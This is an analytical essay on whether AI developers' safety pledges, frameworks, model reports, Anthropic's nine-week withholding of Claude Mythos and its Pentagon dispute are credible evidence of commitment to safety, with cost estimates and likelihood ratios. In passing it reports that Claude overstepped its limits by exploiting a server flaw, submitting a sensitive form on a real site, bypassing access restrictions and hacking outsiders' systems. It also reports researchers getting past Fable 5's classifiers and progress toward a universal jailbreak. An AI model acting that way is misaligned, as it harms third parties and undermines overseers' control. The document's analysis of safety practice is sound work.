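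## Reports, frameworks and pledges that nearly every developer can afford to keep

Many of the promises that developers say they have kept involve tests and documents, such as a safety framework, a report on each new model (often called a model card or system card) or a joint pledge with governments. Seven companies signed the first large joint pledge at the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed another, promising to maintain and follow safety frameworks.

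### What the promises cost

These promises cost little, even by a generous estimate. Suppose an employee costs $1m a year in pay, shares and overheads, and training a model costs $1bn.

| Promise | Assumed work | Cost | Share of training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a joint pledge | A few days for lawyers and executives | $0.1m | 0.01% |
| Publish a safety framework | 10 people for six months | $5m | 0.5% |
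| Publish a report with a model | 20 people for three months | $5m | 0.5% |
| Test a model before release | 50 people for three months, plus $10m of computing | $22.5m | 2.25% |

Everything on the list costs about $33m in total. In the earlier example of a developer worth $1 trillion, an opportunist would keep any promise that cost up to $5bn, about 150 times as much. Even if the work had no other use, an opportunist would hesitate over spending $33m only if full trust were worth less than about $65m to it. The work also has commercial uses, since tests find faults that would embarrass a company after release and reports show customers what the model can do.

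Testing costs much more if it delays a release. Anthropic takes in about $1.3bn a week. If a new model would raise its sales by a tenth, each week of delay costs $130m, four times the total in the table. A developer that holds a model back to finish its tests gives better evidence that it can be trusted than one that runs the same tests while engineers prepare the launch.

A safety framework also becomes expensive when the tests find something dangerous, because the developer must then add safeguards or stop. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Since developers interpret their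 own tests, an opportunist can publish a strict framework, read borderline results leniently and spend little more than the costs in the table.

### Who kept the 2023 White House pledge

If these promises are so easy to keep, nearly every company should have kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. For each item, they looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 company-item pairs independently. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

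The average score was only 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. OpenAI led Anthropic by one item out of 30. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 decisions, so that lead is not useful evidence of which company is more trustworthy.

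The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledge fitted the first group's existing business practices better, which in the model's terms would mean a lower cost of keeping it. Inflection scored 37% despite signing early. The other six early signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. Wealth alone cannot explain their higher scores, because Apple and Nvidia are also wealthy. A company that sells frontier models under its own name has more need to look careful than one that sells phones or chips, and this would raise its score whatever its motives.

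### Whether companies skipped the costlier items

The model predicts that companies will more often skip promises with a high net cost. The average scores for the eight commitments were as follows.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
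| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues give 17% for the security of model weights in their abstract but 23% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir is scored zero in the first and 100% in the second. Palantir's overall score of 37% is consistent only with the zero.

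Some of the pattern fits the prediction. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues point out is clearly encouraged by market forces. All 16 also earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving the institute direct access to their models. They were also the only two to red-team for every kind of risk named in the pledge.

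Other results fit the model less well. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such schemes are cheap for companies of this size. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which must be among the cheapest items on the list. Perhaps nobody rewards companies for these things, so an opportunist would skip them even at a low cost. But the model can fit almost any set of scores if we are free to guess at the rewards.

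The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, so the 17% may partly reflect secrecy. But the researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers could not tell whether the pledge had changed any company's behaviour.

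### The 2026 accord and newer scorecards

A later White House pledge had more demanding terms. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

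Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Breaking it carries no legal penalty, whereas refusing to sign would have publicly snubbed the president. Even a developer that intended to do nothing had reason to sign, so observers should learn almost nothing from the six signatures. The outside auditor and the board committee could tell observers more if companies appoint people who are free to report failures.

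Publishing a safety framework has also become common. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and found that outside checks on compliance were still limited. If a dozen companies with very different reputations all publish frameworks, publishing one does little to distinguish them.

Scorecards that grade quality can distinguish between companies better than a count of documents can. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and that Anthropic led in five of six areas. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) opened with the industry's overall failure to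 deal with "existential" threats. A high grade is evidence of better safety practices, but an opportunist that cared about such rankings would also work to earn one.

### Cheap promises that developers missed

A developer reveals little by keeping a cheap promise, so lapses may be more informative. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. According to Gallagher, its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, six months late. Finishing on time would probably have cost a few million dollars. An opportunist that wanted to look trustworthy would have paid that, so the delay suggests that xAI was either disorganised or indifferent to its reputation for safety.

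xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This was a more expensive promise to keep, because it meant withholding a product. Breaking it is what the model predicts of an opportunist whose costs have outgrown its reward.

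Google had committed to new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model materially better. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggested that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google finished the tests before releasing the update, its lapse was publishing the report a week late.

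That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable at hacking. Under its framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI described the safeguards as active, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Mowshowitz and another outside analyst, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI reinterpreted its promise when keeping it would have interfered with a launch.

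How much such a lapse should lower trust depends on how many releases the critics examined. With the earlier slip rates of 2% for a committed developer and 10% for an opportunist, a single breach lowered belief that the developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.17. Over 20 releases, though, a committed developer has a 33% chance of slipping at least once, and an opportunist has an 88% chance. Learning only that a company slipped at least once in 20 releases therefore lowers that belief less, from 0.5 to 0.27, though the fall is still substantial.

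### When the law requires the report

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into requirements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI take on much the same duties. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill from a Democrat and a Republican in Congress that would apply much the same approach across the United States. It covers safety frameworks, model reports and incident reporting.

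Suppose that without a law, 95% of committed developers and 70% of opportunists would publish a report. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, and seeing a report raises the probability that a developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.58. If a law raises those shares to 99% and 98%, the ratio is 1.01 and a report barely changes that probability. The public gets more reports but learns less about the character of each company that publishes one. Governments may reasonably prefer this outcome, since the reports are useful regardless of why companies publish them.

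The fines alone would not produce such high compliance. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1m per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Companies also comply because breaking a law damages their standing with customers and governments, and because publishing a document is cheap. Gallagher complains that these laws let the companies decide what their frameworks contain and do the checking themselves. A developer still chooses how strict to make its commitments, and that choice can be informative even when the mere fact of publication isn't.

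Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its existing scaling policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding measures to reduce it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and the framework is one of them. Calvin said that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind, and that the framework contained nothing binding on how the company uses its models internally.

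Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. A committed developer might well fear legal penalties for an honest misjudgment under a long, detailed policy. But Anthropic declined an opportunity to make it unlawful for itself to break commitments it had already published. An opportunist would probably decline such an opportunity more often than a committed developer would, so the decision counts modestly against the company.

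Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts in its favour. Amodei told Calvin that the company had played a key role in the law when supporting regulation was "politically perilous", and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic stood to gain from the law, because it already published a safety framework and its rivals would have to do the same. But its support also risked angering politicians who could hurt the company, and an opportunist could have avoided that risk by staying quiet.

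### What a long report can show

A developer can still distinguish itself by publishing more than the law requires. In the same reply to Calvin, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year that were "very costly to us commercially". According to Mowshowitz, the list included Anthropic's extensive reports and model cards. If that is right, a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to publish so much.

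Anthropic spends too little money on its risk reports for them to show that it can be trusted. It publishes one every three to six months, in addition to a report with each model. If 100 people spent three months on every risk report, four a year would cost $100m, or about 0.14% of what the company would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. If the reports helped Anthropic hire 100 researchers for $1m a year less each than they would otherwise demand, the savings alone would cover this cost. The reports may also help it rank first in safety indexes, which gives it publicity that its competitors cannot easily buy.

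The greater risk to the company comes from what the reports reveal, because critics, regulators and rivals can use any admission against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case that the risk from misaligned models is low into separate claims that an outsider can attack one by one. Its section on limitations says that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A profit-maximising company's lawyers might want to cut such passages, but they might also welcome them, since a general warning does the company little harm and protects it if something goes wrong.

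A report that gives specific bad news is harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It published them outside its regular reports, while it was preparing to sell shares and in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

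An opportunist might have published them too. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified the agencies, so the story could have leaked, and a company about to go public has legal reasons not to hide problems. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. If a committed developer would publish in this situation 90% of the time and an opportunist 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an observer's probability that the developer is committed rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase is modest, but larger than the whole list of pledges and frameworks justifies.

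Readers of such reports see only what the developer selects. Amodei conceded this in a September 2026 essay while explaining why outside evaluators should work inside developers. He wrote of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) uses this line to argue that a long report is not necessarily a complete one. If outsiders knew every test a company had run, they would treat a missing result as bad news, and even an opportunistic company would have to publish most of its failures. As long as they don't know, a company's damaging disclosure is the best evidence that it can be trusted when it could have hidden the finding without anyone noticing.

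A company can also disclose the facts and then play them down. Calvin's list included a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about earlier incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. In it, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic deserves some credit for revealing the break-ins, but the letter is a reason to trust its interpretation of them less than the facts it reported.

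## Holding back a finished model: Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

A developer that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales for as long as it waits, which can cost far more than writing a report or making a pledge. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### From internal use to general release

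Anthropic let its staff use an early version widely from February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never held such a review. In later tests the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that attackers could use the same skills if anyone could buy access, so it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for defence.

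Anthropic adds in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. That same month, Anthropic had dropped the policy's commitment to pause development. The decision to withhold Mythos, like the delay of the first Claude in 2022, is therefore evidence of what Anthropic values rather than of whether it keeps its commitments.

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the partner programme. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered all these organisations up to $100m of free usage in total, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4m to groups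 that maintain open-source software. It said it did not plan to put this model on general sale, but hoped to release others of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, and announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join them. The general release came on June 9, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass risky ones to a weaker model. The partners got Mythos 5, which had no block on cybersecurity work. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than the preview.

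Anthropic had waited for safeguards, as it said it would, but outsiders had to take its word that they were good enough. On June 2 it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it said it had them. Testers had by then spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic may simply have been reluctant to reveal a coming launch in its earlier statement. It may also have wanted to launch in June and judged the safeguards more leniently as a result. In a brief first round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards in general.

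### What the delay cost

In October 2026 Amodei listed the Mythos delay among the decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He did not quantify the loss, but a rough estimate is possible.

Anthropic's sacrifice lasted about nine weeks, less than the four-month delay that headlines described. The period from February 24 to June 9 was 15 weeks, but Anthropic spent the first six testing a model it had only just begun to use, and any developer would have needed some of that time. The system card was ready on April 7, so an ordinary launch could have happened then.

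Anthropic's later accounts imply that it took in about $11.6bn in the second quarter, or $8bn over nine weeks. If a general release would have raised sales by a fifth, the company gave up $1.6bn of revenue and perhaps $0.8bn of profit after computing costs. Some customers would also have chosen a rival in those weeks and stayed there. If this cost Anthropic 2% of a year's sales at its third-quarter rate, with the same profit margin, it lost another $0.7bn of profit. These assumptions produce the high estimate in the table. The low estimate assumes that Anthropic's chips were already fully in use, so the new model would mostly have displaced sales of older ones.

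| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on forgone sales | $0.1bn | $0.8bn |
| Customers lost to rivals for good | $0 | $0.7bn |
| Free usage and donations | $0.05bn | $0.1bn |
| Less partner sales, publicity and freed computing power | −$0.3bn | −$0.1bn |
| Net cost | −$0.15bn | $1.5bn |

The net cost could therefore have been anything from slightly below zero to about $1.5bn. Particle News reported that an investment round in late May valued Anthropic at about $965bn. If being trusted was worth 1% of that, an opportunist whom observers gave even odds of being committed would have paid up to $4.8bn to look committed, so the delay would not be evidence of commitment even if it cost $1.5bn. If being trusted was worth only $2bn, a net cost of $1.5bn would raise an observer's belief that Anthropic is committed from 0.5 to 0.75.

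Amodei was talking about Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which may be worth more than nine weeks of sales. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about 32 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos, so the nine weeks used up 28% of the lead over that competitor. "A significant chunk" fairly describes how much of its commercial lead Anthropic gave up. It gave up less of its research lead, because its own staff could use Mythos throughout, while partners that also build AI models, such as Google, had it only for defensive security work.

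Withholding the model also protected it from distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to distil Claude. Most rivals could not query Mythos, so they could not distil it. A company with no interest in safety would value this protection just as much.

### Was there enough computing power to sell it?

*Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI gave investors a simpler explanation in April, which was that Anthropic lacked computing power. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for those investors' money, but a good deal of evidence supports the shortage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $30bn, and the rate rose to $47bn by the end of May. According to Particle News, this demand strained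 Anthropic's supply of computing power, and the company secured more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's businesses. The Amazon deal alone, signed in April, committed Anthropic to spending more than $100bn over ten years, according to InterCapital.

The shortage had not ended by June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only the first two weeks, after which subscribers would pay for what they used. It said it would extend this period "if capacity allows". The steep price cut also suggests the preview had been expensive to run. If so, a company interested only in profit would have lost little by waiting two months for a version that did the same work at less than half the price.

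But a shortage of chips does not explain who got access. A developer with too few chips can charge more, keep a waiting list or sell to its largest customers first. Anthropic chose partners because their software was important, including charities and volunteers who maintain open-source code, and gave them free usage on chips that paying customers wanted. The shortage also does not explain the work on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

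Anthropic's later conduct is also evidence that the shortage does not fully explain the delay. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page shows that in November 2026 the company still sold the unblocked version only to vetted organisations, although it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. The unblocked version takes no more chips to run, so Anthropic must be restricting it for another reason. This restriction costs Anthropic much less than the original delay did, because most customers never need the blocked abilities.

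The chip shortage probably made the delay cheaper without causing it. Records of how Anthropic used its chips in April and May would show how much cheaper. If the company was turning away customers for its older models, the sales it lost by delaying Mythos were close to the low estimate. If it had spare chips, or was using a growing share of its chips to run Mythos for its own researchers, it gave up sales it could have made. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, could check this. It would also help to know whether the June launch date depended on the results of the safeguard tests or on the arrival of new chips.

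### Publicity and the case for regulation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026).

The danger was real, though. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers of both programs, who are outside Anthropic, have since confirmed the flaws by fixing them. Altman's comparison also has customers paying for the shelter, but Anthropic began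 by giving its partners up to $100m of usage.

Altman was nevertheless right that the release was good publicity. Companies commonly use free trials to win customers, and several of Anthropic's partners are among the world's largest software buyers. The restriction also signaled to investors, a few months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that the company had the most capable model. These benefits lowered the net cost of the delay, whatever Anthropic's motives. Publicity could fully explain the delay only if an opportunistic company would prefer nine weeks of attention to nine weeks of sales, which is plausible if chips were scarce but much less plausible otherwise.

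Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. Anthropic did use Mythos to argue for stricter rules. In the model's system card, it wrote that it was "alarming" that the world was on course to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. About two weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic began working with the government on the approach that became a June 2 executive order on advanced AI. At the end of June, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

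An observer can learn little about Anthropic's character from this. A committed developer would want regulation to make its rivals take care, but an opportunist might also want it, to slow them down. They would ask for different rules, since an opportunist would prefer ones that burdened its competitors more than itself. As it turned out, the government acted against Anthropic first.

### Why an opportunist might have waited too

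A company that cared only about profit would have had good reason not to sell an unprotected Mythos in April. Mowshowitz predicted in *Claude Mythos* that letting anyone with a credit card use it would cause chaos, because it would give attackers ways into almost all the world's important software. Victims would have blamed Anthropic and sued. The attacks would also have put Anthropic's own suppliers at risk, including Amazon, which provides much of its computing power and has invested billions of dollars in it. The government might also have stepped in. Anthropic was already discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials when it announced the programme.

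But instead of selling an unprotected model or waiting until June, a company in this position could have added the safeguards it already used on weaker models and launched in late April or May. OpenAI had done something similar in February when it released GPT-5.3-Codex after rating it highly capable at hacking. The best evidence of commitment in the Mythos case is therefore how long Anthropic waited and how strict it made the safeguards, because an opportunist would have been tempted to launch sooner with weaker ones.

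Anthropic set the classifiers strictly enough to block many requests that were probably harmless, though it reported that they triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Diane Penn, its head of product management, defended the arrangement in commercial terms, as "the best product choice for users", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Sending a blocked request to an older model annoys a customer less than refusing it, so the design kept some business that refusals would have lost.

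Anthropic's new rule on customer data is harder to explain commercially. The company now stores for 30 days everything businesses send to its Mythos-class models, so that it can spot attacks that unfold over many requests. Banks and law firms often insist that a supplier store nothing. Anthropic said in June that the rule had real costs with customers, and discussed the problem again in its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. An opportunistic company would probably not have adopted such a rule if it expected few people outside the industry to notice.

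### When the government ordered the same thing

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. An export control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fortune (2026) described the order as the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

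The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other publicly available models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. While protesting, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

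That withdrawal lasted 19 days. If Fable 5 would have added a tenth to sales, the withdrawal cost Anthropic about $240m in revenue, the same per day as the voluntary delay under that assumption. But obeying is not evidence that Anthropic is committed to safety, because an opportunist would have done the same, so the loss should not be counted among Anthropic's sacrifices for safety. Its quick work on the new classifier isn't evidence either, since any company would hurry to get its best product back on sale.

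If the government was willing to shut down a heavily protected model over a minor weakness, it would probably have shut down an unprotected one within days. Anthropic could not have known this in April, but it had reason to suspect it. So some of the sales it gave up when it chose not to launch an unprotected Mythos were ones the government would have stopped anyway.

### What rivals did with similar models

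OpenAI was the rival closest to Anthropic's position. Altman had said in April that it would err on the side of broader releases, but by early June it had nevertheless put a separate hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, out for testing (Liyanage, 2026, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries*). At the end of June, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its main product too, by offering its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI's agreement reveals little about its own priorities, because it had watched the government shut down a competitor's model weeks earlier. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities without any such order.

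OpenAI and Anthropic now have similar arrangements: each sells a general model with some abilities blocked and offers those abilities to vetted customers. The developer gives up some sales to security firms and the goodwill of users whose harmless requests it rejects, but not nine weeks of general sales. Since companies with different attitudes to safety have both adopted the arrangement, an opportunist can evidently accept these losses, and Anthropic deserves little credit for continuing it.

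OpenAI did not voluntarily keep a whole general-purpose model from the public for months in 2026. That comparison favours Anthropic, but the two companies did not face quite the same choice. Anthropic reached this level of capability first, when thousands of the flaws its model could find were still unfixed. Developers that reached it later could release their models after defenders had spent months on repairs. They also lost less by restricting access, because they had no lead to give up.

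OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version in February and released larger ones in stages until the full model came out in November. Amodei, who worked there at the time, helped create the model. Many researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely, but this overlooks the unannounced delay of Claude in 2022. He also thinks Anthropic had better reasons, since it had a list of working attacks while OpenAI had acted on a general fear. The costs differed even more, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and gave up almost no revenue by waiting nine months. The staged release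 was therefore weak evidence of its priorities, even though it lasted more than four times as long as Anthropic's nine-week delay.

### How far the delay should change an observer's mind

Anthropic's decision does well on the first of the five questions, because neither the law nor its own policy required it to wait. On the second, the net cost was probably above zero but under $1.5bn, which is small beside the likely value of trust to a company worth almost $1 trillion. Outsiders can verify the dates, the partners, the prices and many of the flaws, but not whether Anthropic had the chips to launch earlier or when its safeguards became good enough. Anthropic could have ended the delay on any day, so it paid only for the weeks it waited. It paused general releases again in November 2026. The fifth question can't be answered clearly, because no rival had such a model at the time.

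The likelihood ratio is easier to estimate if we split Anthropic's actions into two decisions. The first, in April, was to decline to sell an unprotected model. Say 99% of committed developers would have done the same, but the threat of lawsuits and government action would have persuaded perhaps 90% of opportunists too. That gives a ratio of only 1.1.

Anthropic then waited until June for strong safeguards when it could have launched sooner with weaker ones. Suppose that 85% of committed developers would have waited that long, since some would have judged the weaker safeguards sufficient. The share of opportunists that would have waited depends mostly on the supply of chips. If chips were so scarce that an early launch would have earned little, about 75% of opportunists might have waited. If Anthropic could have served a fair number of new customers, 40% might have. The ratio for this decision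 is then between 1.1 and 2.1.

Multiplying the two gives a ratio of about 1.2 to 2.3 for the whole episode. An observer who began at even odds should now put the probability that Anthropic is committed at between 0.55 and 0.70. The upper end is a larger change than a collection of published frameworks can justify, but it is far from proof. Better information about the chips could widen the range considerably. If records showed that Anthropic had plenty of spare computing power in May, perhaps only 20% of opportunists would have waited, which would raise the ratio to 4.7 and the probability to 0.82.

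## Losing a government customer: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On February 24, 2026, Dario Amodei met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss two military uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted terms of the kind that Anthropic refused, so its decision can be compared with theirs. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is harder to compare, because no rival had a similar model at the time.

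### From a contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

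Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

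According to DW, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations. The Pentagon offered new contract language shortly before the deadline, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its legal wording would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

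At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He would also stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

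Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. A senior Pentagon official had also emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, writing "I think we are very close here".

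The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

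On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the meantime, Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

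### What Anthropic could expect to lose

Only the cost that Anthropic expected when it refused is evidence of its character. Suppose an opportunistic developer expects a refusal to cost $100m and earn it $300m in goodwill. It refuses, and the government's retaliation costs it $2bn. The developer would have signed if it had known, so the larger loss doesn't show that it is any less opportunistic.

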